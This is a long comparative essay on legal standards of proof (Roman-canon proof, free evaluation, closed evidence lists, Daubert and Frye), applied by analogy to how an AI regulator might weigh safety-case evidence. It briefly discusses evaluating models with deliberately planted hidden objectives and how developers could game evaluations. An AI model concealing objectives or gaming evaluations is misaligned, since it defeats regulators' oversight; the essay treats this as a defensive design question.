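Damaška argues that Roman-canon proof did not compel a judge to impose death or maiming on evidence he found unreliable. The judge first had to satisfy himself that the eyewitnesses were unimpeachable or that the confession was true. For these punishments, Damaška therefore rejects the Enlightenment critics' complaint that the system made judges convict people they believed innocent. The rules were more rigid when a judge was convinced of guilt but lacked full proof. He could then be barred from imposing death or maiming, though practice varied between courts and a minority of jurists would have allowed it.

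On this account, the system worked much like a minimum-evidence rule for the gravest crimes. That complicates Damaška's own view that such rules may still be useful. If he is right about how the system operated, courts turned to torture because they could not impose the full punishment without a confession, not because a confession obliged them to convict. A minimum-evidence rule creates the same kind of need for evidence.

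Such a rule therefore seems safe only if an honest applicant can normally obtain the required evidence and a dishonest one cannot easily manufacture it. An outside red-team report like exhibit B could meet both conditions if the developer does not control the team. A clean interpretability finding does not yet meet the second, because a developer can get one by using a method that rarely finds anything.

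### From fixed weights to inner conviction

Jurists had complained about torture for centuries before the eighteenth-century Enlightenment reformers took up the cause. They added a different idea of who should judge. The Italian reformer Cesare Beccaria preferred the ordinary good sense of jurors to the learning of judges who were used to finding people guilty. Voltaire was tempted to abolish every rule and rely only on the conscience and good sense of the magistrates, but he asked who could guarantee that these would not go astray.

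The French Constituent Assembly debated a compromise in January 1791. As Della Torre recounts, Robespierre wanted a conviction to require both the proofs that the law prescribed and the judge's own belief in guilt. The Neapolitan jurist Gaetano Filangieri had already proposed such a system. Adrien Duport, who was presenting the bill, replied that Robespierre's proposal would produce very bad judges instead of excellent jurors, and the Assembly sided with Duport.

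The instruction the Assembly issued to jurors later that year reads like a point-by-point repeal of Roman-canon proof. Jurors did not have to explain how they became convinced, or accept as true whatever a given number of witnesses attested. They were to ask themselves, in silence, what impression the evidence for and against the accused had made on their reason, and to answer only one question: "Avez-vous une intime conviction?" (Are you inwardly convinced?) Such a jury could easily have convicted Seius. But Della Torre points out that the formula was also supposed to set the standard of proof, and the word "intime" places the conviction inside the juror without indicating how strong it must be.

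In England, Bentham attacked a different set of rules, which kept evidence out of court altogether. Fisher (2023), in *Truth, Reason, Justice, and Evidence Law*, notes that his approach later became known as "free proof". As Lee explains it, Bentham judged a procedure mainly by whether courts applied the law to the true facts. Imperfect kinds of evidence can still help to establish those facts, so a court that rejects a whole kind without examining the item loses information. Bentham dismissed the reply that exclusion is fair to the accused. He called it the foxhunter's reason, because it treats the accused like a fox that must be given a head start. On this view, an assessor should read exhibit C and discount it for its weaknesses, which again assumes that the assessor knows how much to discount.

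### Savigny's argument and the fear of arbitrary judges

Prussia adopted free evaluation by a law of 17 July 1846, which required judges to decide by their free conviction, drawn from the whole of the trial. Germany's present code of criminal procedure uses almost the same words. The best argument for the change came from Friedrich Carl von Savigny, a legal scholar who was then Prussia's minister for legislation. In a memorandum that Ambos summarises, he argued that certainty about a fact rests on many separate elements whose combined effect is particular to each case, so no general rule can set in advance how much evidence is enough.

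The bloody sword is strong evidence against Seius if he was alone in the shed with Titius, but much weaker if a third man was inside and Seius had run in to help. A rule that makes the sword a quarter proof in both situations will be wrong in at least one. An item's weight, expressed as a likelihood ratio, depends on what else the assessor knows, as with the overlap between exhibits A and B. To allow for this, the law would need a separate weight for every combination of evidence, and just ten kinds of evidence, each either present or absent, give 1,024 combinations.

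Many of Savigny's contemporaries, however, saw legal proof as the only effective protection against arbitrary judges, and they distrusted professional judges who were not independent of the government. Ambos cites a similar explanation for the original rules, that judges in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries were often friends of the nobles who appointed them and had little legal education. Writers of the fascist school later wanted judges free of formal rules so that they could use criminal law for repression.

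Savigny replied that a judge free to weigh the evidence still has to follow the rules of logic and experience, but finds and applies them himself. He also thought that public, oral trials made the old protection unnecessary. That second argument is little help to an AI regulator, because the public cannot watch an assessor weigh a safety case when much of it is commercially confidential or would help people misuse the model.

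His main argument also shows only that fixed weights will often be wrong. An assessor's own weights may be wrong more often, particularly if a government wants the model approved. Ambos thinks the argument defeats minimum-evidence rules as well, which seems too strong. A minimum-evidence rule needs only the generalisation that decisions made without a certain item of evidence go wrong too often. It does not have to state what every combination of evidence is worth.

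The argument is also stronger for some kinds of evidence than for others. If many developers run the same capability evaluation in the same way, a regulator can use the record to estimate how much weight a clean result deserves, at least until models change enough to make the record obsolete. Interpretability findings have no such record, so Savigny's objection applies to them almost completely.

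The Prussian legislators were only half convinced. They kept their strictest rules, the old evidence rules of 1805, for the cases where a mistake was worst. A court could convict only under those rules if the penalty was death or life imprisonment. If the evidence fell short, the court could replace death with life imprisonment, or life with a fixed term, which was extraordinary punishment under another name.

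### Written reasons and appeals

German courts have since limited free evaluation without returning to fixed weights. In 1953 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, still held that the trial judge's personal certainty was decisive, even if doubts remained objectively possible. In 1958 it ruled that judges who set out their evidence in a judgment must connect it without gaps and assess it from every relevant angle. Later decisions required the judge's certainty to rest on objective grounds. Appeal courts, which once reviewed only errors of law, now also review the judge's reasoning.

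Suppose a German court convicted Seius because of his threat and the bloody sword, but did not address in its judgment whether anyone else had been in the shed. The appeal court could overturn the verdict for that omission without deciding who killed Titius. An AI assessor under the same duty would have to explain what a red-team report adds to the capability evaluations. A reviewer could then see whether the assessor had counted the same evidence twice, without needing a better estimate of the risk than the assessor's.

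This kind of review can also produce new fixed rules. Ambos quotes a German author's example from drink-driving cases. Once a driver's blood alcohol reaches 1.1 per mille, the judge cannot find that the driver was fit to drive. This is in effect a rule of legal proof, but it has a better foundation than the two-witness rule, which rested partly on a biblical maxim, because researchers can repeatedly measure how alcohol affects drivers. An AI regulator might eventually be able to set similar rules for some capability evaluations, and it could use its record of reasoned decisions to show when it had reached that point.

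The reasons a judge writes down may not be the ones that persuaded them. Lee, citing Damaška, gives the example of a judge who has seen illegally obtained evidence and must write the judgment as if it had played no part. An assessor who wants to approve a model can likewise write a respectable justification afterwards. Ambos also thinks lawyers make too much of the fact that juries give no reasons, since twelve people who deliberate together have to reason even if they never publish their reasoning. A regulator could use the same safeguard by having several assessors argue the case before any of them drafts a decision.

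Review also works only if someone asks for it. The philosopher Larry Laudan, whose work Lee discusses, objects that where courts hear appeals against convictions but not acquittals, wrongful acquittals go uncorrected. The same imbalance would be more dangerous at an AI regulator. Developers would appeal against refusals, but nobody with access to the file would have a reason to appeal against an approval, so review would mostly correct wrongful refusals, which are less serious than wrongful approvals. The regulator would need to send a share of its approvals to review automatically, or give some outside body the right to challenge them.

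### Bentham, Laudan and Damaška

Laudan gave Bentham's position its most careful modern form in *Truth, Error, and Criminal Law* (2006). In Lee's account, he holds that a criminal trial exists to tell the guilty from the innocent, and that every rule of evidence should be judged by whether it reduces mistakes. A society may still decide that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, but it should express that preference in the standard of proof, with the formula

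standard of proof = 1 / (1 + 1/n)

where n is how many times worse a wrongful conviction is. If n is 10, the court must be about 91 per cent sure. This is the calculation behind the 95 per cent standard in the earlier example. Once the standard is in place, Laudan wants the rest of the system to look for the truth without favouring either side. Rules that exclude relevant evidence for the sake of fairness usually fail his test.

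Laudan criticizes *Griffin v. California*, the 1965 decision in which the US Supreme Court stopped jurors from drawing conclusions from a defendant's refusal to testify, because he thinks it deprives them of useful information. His argument is persuasive for AI developers, whether or not it is right for defendants. A company seeking a permit has no obvious claim to a right to silence, so an assessor should be free to count a missing red-team report against the company.

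For exhibit C, Laudan's approach would have the regulator express its caution through the standard of proof and admit the interpretability finding unless it makes decisions worse. Laudan wants rules of evidence tested against results, and a regulator could test a rule excluding such findings. It could use models in which researchers had either planted a hidden objective or not. Two groups of assessors would get the same files on these models, except that only one group's files would include the interpretability findings, and the regulator would compare the groups' mistakes. If the group with the findings approved a larger number of dangerous models, that would be a better reason to exclude such findings than any general theory of evidence.

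Lee compares Bentham, Laudan and Damaška, and sides mostly with Damaška. In Lee's view, Bentham trusted reason too much and Laudan reduced truth to managing error. A verdict can be correct by luck, so accuracy alone does not justify it. Damaška treats rules of evidence as part of what makes a belief justified, because they discipline people whose reasoning is limited. Lee concludes from this that the law should focus less on how much evidence courts admit and more on whether they can justify their findings to others.

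For an AI regulator, Lee and Laudan disagree less than they seem to. Laudan's test requires knowing which decisions were mistaken. With catastrophic risks, the regulator may learn this too late or never, since a dangerous model can go for years without causing a disaster. Until better feedback exists, the quality of the assessor's reasons is one of the few available signs of whether the decisions are accurate. But good reasons matter chiefly because they make mistakes less likely, and if tests like the one above showed that they did not, Laudan would have the stronger argument.

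Lee is less reliable on the Middle Ages. Lee credits Damaška with the view that the founders of Roman-canon proof thought authoritative rules could establish the truth and took little account of human limits. But the sentence quoted in support includes the words "we are told", which suggests that Damaška was reporting other people's opinion. Damaška himself writes that Roman-canon authorities recognised that applying the rules mechanically would often produce inaccurate verdicts. Knowing more may therefore not be enough for a modern regulator to do better, since the jurists understood the weakness of their rules, and of confessions under torture, and kept both for centuries because they had no alternative they could accept.

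Some minimum-evidence rules have outlived that system. Ambos cites the Dutch code of criminal procedure, which bars convictions based only on one witness's statement. The European Court of Human Rights considered a related problem in *Adamčo v. Slovakia* (2019), where it looked for appropriate safeguards around the use of testimony from an accomplice with immunity to convict a defendant. International criminal courts generally reject a rule against convicting on one witness's testimony, because their judges weigh evidence freely.

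Damaška wants any new rules of this kind to rest on scientific insight and to be introduced in small steps. For frontier AI, that would mean showing that approvals go wrong more often without a particular kind of evidence than with it. Regulators have made too few approval decisions to show this, so for now they would have to justify a minimum-evidence rule by argument and by trials on models with known faults.

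## Closed lists of evidence in modern codes

A country that gives up legal proof can still limit the kinds of evidence its judges may weigh. Germany does this for questions of guilt. China's code lists eight kinds of evidence. Indonesia's listed five for more than four decades, until a new code took effect in January 2026 with a clause that admits almost any evidence. China and Indonesia wrote their original lists before emails and chat logs were common evidence, and later had to find a way to deal with them. An AI regulator with a closed list would have the same problem whenever researchers invented a new method.

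### What a list offers

With a closed list of evidence, the prosecution knows before the trial what forms its proof can take, and the defence knows what it may have to answer. If AI safety cases used such a list, a developer planning a release would know which studies to commission, perhaps a year before it needed them.

The law can also set a procedure for each kind of evidence. The Indonesian Constitutional Court's *Summary of Decision for Case Number 50/PUU-XXIII/2025*, from June 2025, sets out the old code's conditions for witness evidence, which would not make sense for a knife or a blood test. Witnesses had to testify in court and under oath, their opinions did not count, and one witness was not enough. An unsworn statement could only strengthen other evidence.

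The National People's Congress's *Criminal Procedure Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2018)* has different exclusion rules for different kinds of evidence. A court must exclude a confession that police extorted by torture. If police broke the rules while seizing a knife or a letter, the court excludes the item only if the breach is likely to do serious damage to justice and the investigators neither correct it nor reasonably explain it. The distinction is sensible because torture can produce a false confession, while an unlawful search does not change the knife. An AI regulator could likewise require a capability evaluation to include the results of every run, and an expert's opinion to include a declaration of financial ties.

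A list also leaves assessors less room for arbitrary choice. Without one, an assessor who dislikes a developer could dismiss its evidence as the wrong kind, and an assessor under political pressure could accept an endorsement from almost anyone. But the protection is only partial, because an assessor who is free to weigh the evidence can admit a listed item and then give it almost no weight.

### Germany's four means of proof

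German lawyers call their closed list *Strengbeweis*, or strict proof. A criminal court may establish guilt or innocence only through witnesses, experts, documents and its own inspection. Almost any information can come in through one of these categories, because they describe how information reaches the court. A chat log can be a document, or someone who took part in the chat can testify about it. An expert presents a DNA match. A new technology therefore rarely needs a new category.

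An AI regulator could copy this by listing formats, such as test records, expert reports and inspections by its own staff, and leaving methods off the list. Exhibit C, the interpretability finding, would then count as an expert report and be subject to the rules for those reports. Such a list would stay usable for longer than one that named methods, but it would not address the main doubt about C, which is whether the method works.

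Ambos finds the German list hard to justify. Most limits on evidence protect a right, such as human dignity, and he cannot see which right this one protects. He also repeats a 1974 complaint by the legal scholar Arzt that free evaluation lets in material from outside the list.

Suppose a defendant turns pale when a witness walks in. Nobody has offered his pallor as evidence, and it does not fit easily into any of the four categories. But the judge has seen it, and German law requires judges to base their verdict on the whole trial. Arzt seems right that a list cannot control what persuades a judge. It can still control what the judge may rely on in the written judgment, which an appeal court will read. If the other evidence would not support a conviction, the appeal court can find the gap. The list constrains the judge much less where the permitted evidence would support either verdict, because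 the judge can then convict on the pallor and cite only the permitted evidence.

### Stretching a category

Indonesia's 1981 code listed five kinds of evidence: witnesses, experts, documents, the defendant's own statement and *petunjuk*, which means "indications". According to Indonesia at Melbourne, a University of Melbourne blog, petunjuk was an inference from the other four kinds or, more controversially, something else. Courts often seemed to use it for evidence that did not fit the other four. When prosecutors began to offer emails, messages and CCTV footage, some judges admitted them as petunjuk and others refused.

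The code did not list physical evidence, although prosecutors had long brought weapons and stolen goods to trial. A bloody sword like Seius's could count only if the prosecution tied it to a listed kind of evidence, such as an expert's report on the blood.

Courts can also stretch a category that has a clear meaning. Indonesian law originally defined a witness as someone who had personally heard, seen or experienced the events. Indonesia's Constitutional Court recounts that in 2011 it extended the definition to anyone who could provide information relevant to the case, even if they had not been there.

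China's older list probably also had to be read broadly. The National People's Congress's *Criminal Procedure Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), an English text that keeps the wording from before the 2012 amendment, lists seven categories of evidence and does not mention electronic data. A prosecutor would have had to present a suspect's emails under another category, most plausibly documents or audio-visual materials.

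Stretching a listed category is quick, because a judge can do it in the first case that needs it. But it defeats much of the list's purpose. In Indonesia, whether a message counted as evidence depended on which judge heard the case, so neither side could know in advance. The rules for handling evidence may also suit the new material badly. Indonesian judges have been strict about seeing original documents but have rarely checked who held a piece of evidence between its seizure and the trial. Because anyone can copy a digital file perfectly or alter it without trace, checking who held it matters much more than seeing the original.

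How closed a list of evidence is depends largely on its vaguest category. If an AI regulator listed "expert judgement" without defining it, a developer could submit an otherwise excluded finding by putting it in a signed opinion. Indonesian courts admitted emails in a similar way, under the category of petunjuk ("indication").

### Amending the list

China's legislators added electronic data to the code in 2012. They put it in the eighth category, with audio-visual materials. The same amendment raised the number of categories from seven to eight by separating physical evidence from documents, which had been a single category. It also renamed "expert conclusions" as "expert opinions", which suggests, at least in English translation, that a court need not accept what the expert concludes.

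The Chinese list is not clearly closed. The article first defines evidence as all materials that prove the facts of a case, then names eight kinds. The older text read "There shall be the following seven categories of evidence", whereas the newer one reads "Evidence shall include". A lawyer with an unlisted kind of evidence could argue that it meets the general definition, and an opponent could reply that the list would then be pointless. A regulator that lists kinds of evidence should state whether the list is closed.

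Amending a closed list gives people notice of what evidence will count, which stretching its existing categories does not, but amendment is slow. China adopted its code in 1979 and amended it in 1996, 2012 and 2018, so it could take more than a decade to add a new kind of evidence. In Indonesia, electronic evidence became clearly admissible only through a separate law in 2008, 27 years after the code. Physical evidence followed in 2026. A regulator can usually change its own list faster than a parliament can change a code, but methods for testing AI models can change within months.

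A category added to the list also has to fit the rules written for the older categories. China's exclusion rule names confessions, witness testimony, victims' statements, physical evidence and documents, but not electronic data, which a neighbouring article does mention. A judge who learns that police copied a phone unlawfully must find a rule elsewhere or reason by analogy. If the messages are like documents, the investigators may be able to keep them in evidence by giving a reasonable explanation, but if they are more like a statement by the suspect, the stricter rule for confessions seems to fit better.

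### Adding a residual clause

Indonesia's new code took a third approach. It kept four of the old kinds, dropped petunjuk, and added four others.

| Kind of evidence | 1981 code | Code in force since 2 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Witness testimony | Yes | Yes |
| Expert testimony | Yes | Yes |
| Documents | Yes | Yes |
| The defendant's testimony | Yes | Yes |
| Petunjuk ("indications") | Yes | No |
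| Physical evidence | No | Yes |
| Electronic evidence | No, but a 2008 law admitted it | Yes |
| Judicial observation | No | Yes |
| Anything else usable as proof at trial, if lawfully obtained | No | Yes |

The last entry makes the list open. The other seven kinds of evidence can still have their own handling rules, but a court no longer has to reject an item because it fits none of those kinds.

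The clause requires only that the evidence be obtained lawfully, which has little to do with whether it is reliable. A lie detector reading, for example, can be lawful and still be unreliable. Another part of the same article bars evidence that a judge declares to be inauthentic or illegally obtained, and many people have described it as Indonesia's first real statutory rule of exclusion. According to Indonesia at Melbourne, the rule is unlikely to restrain much. The code lets judges check authenticity but does not require them to. The rule also applies only at trial, after the police may already have arrested and detained the suspect. A Supreme Court judge, Pudjoharsoyo, has argued in an article that judges may admit illegally obtained evidence if excluding it would be disproportionate, although the provision does not mention proportionality.

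Italy's code of criminal procedure has a residual clause with better conditions. Under Article 189, a judge may admit a kind of evidence that the law does not regulate if it is suited to establishing the facts and does not interfere with a person's moral freedom (their freedom to decide what to say and do). The judge must first hear the parties on how the court should take the evidence.

The first condition is a rudimentary reliability test, and the hearing serves in place of handling rules, which a new kind of evidence necessarily lacks. An AI regulator could use the hearing to settle, before anyone knows the result, how a developer will run an unfamiliar test and what would count as failure. That would make it harder for the developer to try several versions and submit the best. The Italian clause has a weakness: "suited to establishing the facts" is vague, so two judges could reasonably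 disagree about the same method. A developer would have less notice of which evidence would be accepted than under a closed list, though it would at least know what it had to show.

### The dispute over judicial observation

The most contested entry on the new Indonesian list is judicial observation, which the code does not define. It replaced petunjuk, a change that Tajuddin (2026), in *Penghapusan Alat Bukti Petunjuk dan Pengakuan Pengamatan Hakim dalam KUHAP Baru*, regards as fundamental to the system of proof. According to Indonesia at Melbourne, judicial observation is likely to cover site visits, reconstructions, demonstrations of weapons and a witness's demeanour. Site visits are unremarkable, since inspection is one of the four means of proof in German courts. Demeanour is more troubling, because only the judge knows what impression it made.

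An advocate, Hanter Oriko Siregar, challenged the provision before Indonesia's Constitutional Court in case 92. He argued that evidence is something the parties present so that everyone can examine and dispute it in open court. If a judge's own observations count as evidence, the judge helps to prove the case as well as assessing it. The deputy law minister answered for the government in June 2026, as the court reported in *Govt* (2026). He called judicial observation an "evaluative evidentiary tool" that judges would use to check whether testimony, documents and other evidence were consistent. Prosecutors would still have to prove the charges.

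The government's answer is hard to reconcile with the text. Judges already compare pieces of evidence when they weigh them, and don't need a separate entry on the list to do it. If observation is an additional piece of evidence, the judge may count a witness's testimony twice, once as testimony and again as the impression it made. The government may intend observation to mean only comparing the evidence, but the code does not limit judges to that reading.

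Three law students brought another challenge, case 118. They argued that a defendant cannot verify a judge's impression or ask another expert to test it. They also feared that prosecutors would bring cases with a single piece of evidence and rely on the judge to supply a second. Indonesia's Constitutional Court declared their petition inadmissible on 12 May 2026 in *Putusan Nomor 118/PUU-XXIV/2026* (2026). It found the petition too unclear to consider, partly because its arguments and its final request relied on different articles of the constitution. The court therefore did not decide whether judicial observation is constitutional, and in June it was still hearing Siregar's case. A petition about the new status of physical evidence also failed because the petitioners had not shown how that status harmed their constitutional rights, according to the court's *Petitioners Fail to Explain Constitutional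 Harm in KUHAP Review* (2026).

Siregar's objection is relevant to an AI assessor that runs its own evaluations, because the assessor then produces evidence in a case it will decide. The students' complaint suggests a remedy: the assessor can record its test procedure and results and let the developer challenge them before the decision. A judge cannot do this with an impression of a witness. An assessor's unrecorded sense that a model "seems safe" after a week of use should not count as evidence on either side.

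### Why a wider list weakens a minimum

Indonesia's old code combined its closed list with a minimum-evidence rule. A judge could convict only if there were at least two valid pieces of evidence and the judge personally believed the defendant was guilty. In 2025, the country's Constitutional Court identified this as the "negative proof theory", which is what legal historians call such rules.

How strict a rule like this is depends on what counts as a piece of evidence. Suppose police in 2005 found a stolen phone in a suspect's bag, with messages about the theft on it. The phone did not count by itself, and the messages counted only if the judge was willing to call them petunjuk, so the police would probably have needed a witness or an expert as well. The new code still requires two pieces of evidence, but the requirement is much weaker because the phone now counts as physical evidence and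 the messages count as electronic evidence.

The new code makes this more important by moving the rule to an earlier stage. Police now need two pieces of evidence to name someone as a suspect, arrest them or detain them. The Constitutional Court had already imposed that minimum for naming a suspect in 2014, but this is the first statute to adopt it, and ministers have promoted it as a protection for citizens. Indonesia at Melbourne's second article on the code argues that the rule offers little protection, because it sets a minimum number of pieces of evidence but no minimum strength. A text message and a witness's second-hand account could be enough. A suspect can ask a judge to review the decision before trial, but the judge also checks only whether the police had two pieces.

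Two independent pieces of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each multiply the odds of guilt by 1.44 and satisfy the Indonesian rule, while a single piece with a ratio of 50 fails it. The Roman-canon requirement of a half proof before torture was at least an attempt to grade the evidence, so a bloody dagger alone was not enough. The Indonesian rule applies at a similar stage, since it controls when the police may detain a suspect, and detention gives them a chance to extract a confession.

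By contrast, the new code has dropped the minimum at trial. A court may convict if it finds the offence "lawfully and convincingly proven", and Indonesia at Melbourne reads this as removing the need for a second piece of evidence. If that reading is right, the law students' fear about judicial observation was slightly misplaced, because a prosecutor whose one piece of evidence convinced the judge would not need the judge to supply another.

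Dropping the minimum number of pieces of evidence is defensible in principle, since one strong piece can prove more than several weak ones. German judges convict without a minimum, but they have to give reasons that an appeal court will examine closely. Indonesian judges, according to the blog, often fail to give adequate reasons, and the government has used criminal charges against its critics. Indonesia removed the closed list and the minimum together while its other controls were weak. Fraher explains the strict medieval rules by the strong temptations judges faced and the few other restraints on them, which suggests that this was a bad time to remove both.

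China's minimum evidence requirement depends less on how broad its list is. A Chinese court may not convict on the defendant's statement alone, and almost any second item of evidence would satisfy that rule. But the same article also requires evidence for every fact on which the conviction rests, confirmation that each item is authentic, and proof beyond reasonable doubt. Adding electronic data to the list made a second item easier to find without making the other conditions easier to meet.

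If an AI regulator required every safety case to include at least two kinds of evidence, the rule would have some force as long as the list of kinds was short and they failed for different reasons. Each addition to the list would weaken the rule. A catch-all category would remove almost all its force, because a developer could count a benchmark score and a blog post about the benchmark as two kinds. Splitting a category would also weaken it. When China's legislators separated physical evidence from documents, they would have weakened the rule there if it had counted kinds. The regulator can avoid this problem by naming the evidence it requires, such as an outside red-team report like exhibit B. It could then add new kinds of evidence to the list without making that requirement easier to meet.

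## Reliability tests for new expert evidence in common law courts

A regulator can also set no fixed categories of evidence and instead check whether the method behind each item works. American courts treat expert evidence this way. They bar no kind of expertise by name, but the side that calls an expert must first satisfy the judge that the expert's method is reliable. The approach is about a century old, and researchers have studied how well judges apply it.

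### Frye and Daubert

In 1922 James Frye was tried for murder in Washington. His lawyers wanted to call William Marston, a psychologist who had measured Frye's blood pressure during questioning and believed his denial of the killing. The judge refused, and in 1923 the appeal court agreed. It held that a scientific method must have gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs", and that Marston's lie detector had not.

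The *Frye* test lets judges rely on what experts think instead of assessing the science themselves, and its results are fairly predictable when the experts agree. But the result depends heavily on who counts as the field. A field made up of lie detector operators would have accepted Marston's method, which psychologists in general doubted.

The Supreme Court replaced the test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two children had been born with malformed limbs after their mothers took Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The manufacturer's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and no study had found that the drug caused birth defects. The families offered eight experts who relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of the published data. The lower courts excluded these experts because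 the field did not generally accept their methods.

The Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence, which date from 1975 and do not mention general acceptance, had displaced *Frye*. Judges now had to assess reliability themselves, and the Court suggested five factors for doing so. The last column of the table adapts these factors to exhibit A, the capability evaluations.

| Factor | Question for the judge | Equivalent question about exhibit A |
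|---|---|---|
| Testing | Has anyone tested the method in a way that could have shown it to be wrong? | Has anyone run the evaluations on models known to have the dangerous ability? |
| Peer review and publication | Have other scientists had a chance to find its flaws? | Have outside researchers seen the tasks and the scoring? |
| Error rate | How often does it give a wrong answer? | How often does a model with the ability fail the tests? |
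| Standards | Do rules control how people use it? | Do rules fix the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts? |
| General acceptance | Do scientists in the field accept it? | Do evaluators outside the company accept it? |

The Court meant the factors as a guide, so evidence from a method that fails one can still be admitted. Koehler (2019) calls them "sensible, but vague", because a judge has no obvious way to know whether an error rate is comfortably low or a laboratory's controls are adequate. He thinks judges should look to the broader scientific community. This would bring back part of *Frye*, but judges would consult a wider group than the people who practise the method.

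When the case went back to the appeal court, the court applied the new test and in 1995 excluded the families' experts again, partly because they had done their research for the lawsuit and had not published it. Several large states, including California and New York, still use versions of *Frye*.

### Joiner, Kumho Tire and Rule 702

Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, blamed his illness on PCBs, chemicals he had been exposed to at work. His experts relied partly on a study in which infant mice developed a different cancer after being injected with massive doses. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts' testimony. It held that a judge may reject an opinion when the data are too far removed from the conclusion and only the expert's word connects them. Exhibit D, the signed opinion that the model is safe,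 would fail on this ground unless the expert explained how the evidence led to that conclusion.

The Court also held in *Joiner* that appeal courts should overturn such rulings only when the trial judge has abused their discretion. Two judges can therefore reach opposite decisions about the same method, and both decisions can stand. A regulator could avoid this by ruling once on a method and applying the ruling to every developer.

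*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) concerned a tyre that blew out on a minivan, killing a passenger. An engineer who had looked at the tyre and felt it was ready to testify that it was defective. The Supreme Court held that judges must check the reliability of all experts, so an expert cannot avoid the test by claiming to rely on skill or experience rather than science. Judges may choose whichever factors suit the kind of expertise.

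The test is now in Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires an expert's testimony to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. Since December 2023 the rule has also stated that the side offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. The Supreme Court had already set that standard, but the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts the federal rules, explains that many courts had been treating the requirements as questions of weight, letting doubtful experts testify and leaving the jury to discount them. The amendment was meant to stop judges from turning a reliability test back into free evaluation. The committee's note on the amendment also warned forensic experts against claiming certainty when their methods depend on subjective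 judgement.

"More likely than not" is a low standard for reliability. A judge can admit evidence from a method while thinking there is a 45 per cent chance that the method is unreliable, and the jurors will usually never learn of that doubt. An assessor who both tests the method and weighs the result should take the doubt into account, because passing a reliability test means only that the evidence deserves some weight.

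The Supreme Court of Canada has adopted similar factors. In 2011 England's Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed a statutory reliability test for criminal trials. The government declined to legislate, but the courts' practice directions have listed similar factors since 2014.

### The stalled rule on AI output

Rule 702 applies to witnesses who testify as experts. If an expert uses an AI system to reach a conclusion, the judge can examine the system's reliability. But a police officer with no technical knowledge might report that facial recognition software picked out the defendant, and the rule does not clearly apply to that. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a forthcoming article in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin identifies the same gap, though he thinks the American rules otherwise work well for AI evidence.

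The committee tried to close the gap by proposing Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. It voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026. Some respondents thought the problem did not exist yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others said it was already occurring, especially in criminal cases. Most respondents thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

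In May 2026 the committee rewrote the proposal to cover only artificial intelligence, but decided not to publish the new version until it had consulted technical experts. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* says a symposium on whether the rule was needed was scheduled for October. Rule 707 is still a draft. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that it would not take effect for more than three years, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

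The draft is still useful to an AI regulator because the committee had to decide what to do about methods that nobody can explain. Under the revised version, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances, other proof could be enough, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate. Under the accompanying note, judges should reject an unexplained process in most cases, but a party can make up for the missing explanation with an expert account of the system's training and validation studies. Judges should also consider whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and on what terms they had access to it.

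This order of priority seems right, because an assessor can learn more from a measured error rate than from an explanation that sounds plausible, provided the tests resemble the case at hand. The same questions would apply to parts of a safety case, since developers often use one AI model to grade another's answers in capability evaluations.

For deepfakes, or convincing AI forgeries, the committee is instead drafting a rule to keep in reserve, because only fifteen judges in a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, reported having dealt with the issue. A regulator could likewise prepare reliability standards for kinds of evidence that developers do not yet submit, and save some years of drafting when they do.

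### How well judges apply the tests

*Daubert* requires judges with little scientific training to evaluate science. In *Asking the gatekeepers*, Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001) examined whether they could do so by surveying a random sample of 400 state court judges, proportionately stratified to represent the country's state judiciary. Of the judges approached, 71 per cent took part in the first stage, a telephone interview.

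The judges overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers, whichever test their state used. But only 5 per cent showed a clear understanding of falsifiability (whether some possible observation could prove a theory wrong), and only 4 per cent, or about 16 judges, showed a clear understanding of error rates. The judges disagreed about how much each factor mattered, though they gave general acceptance more weight than the others.

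The study's standard for clear understanding may have been demanding, and a judge who cannot define falsifiability in an interview might still recognise an untested theory in a hearing where lawyers for both sides explain it. The result for error rates is harder to excuse, because a method has at least two, one for false alarms and one for misses, and a judge who confuses them can badly misjudge what a positive result is worth. *The Hidden Daubert Factor* (2014) notes that earlier studies found judges used error rates less often than the other factors.

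Judges may have improved since. *Judges and Forensic Science Education* (2021) summarises a later national survey by CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics. On average, judges underestimated the error rates of most forensic methods, but by much less than lay people, lawyers or some forensic practitioners did. Judges with more training said they excluded more evidence. Training may have made them stricter, or judges who were already sceptical may have sought more training.

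Flores and Richardson, in *Examining the Effects of the Daubert Trilogy on Expert Evidence Practices*, recall that some commentators expected *Daubert* to have little effect on admissibility. *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony* (Krafka, Dunn and colleagues, 2002) compared two surveys of federal judges, one from 1991 and one sent to all 619 active district judges in 1998. The 1998 survey asked each judge about their most recent civil trial with expert testimony, with instructions not to substitute a more interesting one. Judges in 1998 were more likely than those in 1991 to examine expert testimony before trial and to limit or exclude it.

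Cheng and Yoon (2005), in *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?*, studied how often defendants moved their cases from state court to federal court, where *Daubert* applies. Defendants can sometimes do this. If *Daubert* were stricter than *Frye*, defendants in *Frye* states would have a reason to move, and would lose it if their state adopted *Daubert*. Connecticut adopted *Daubert* in 1997 while neighbouring New York kept *Frye*, but the study found no significant difference in how often defendants moved their cases.

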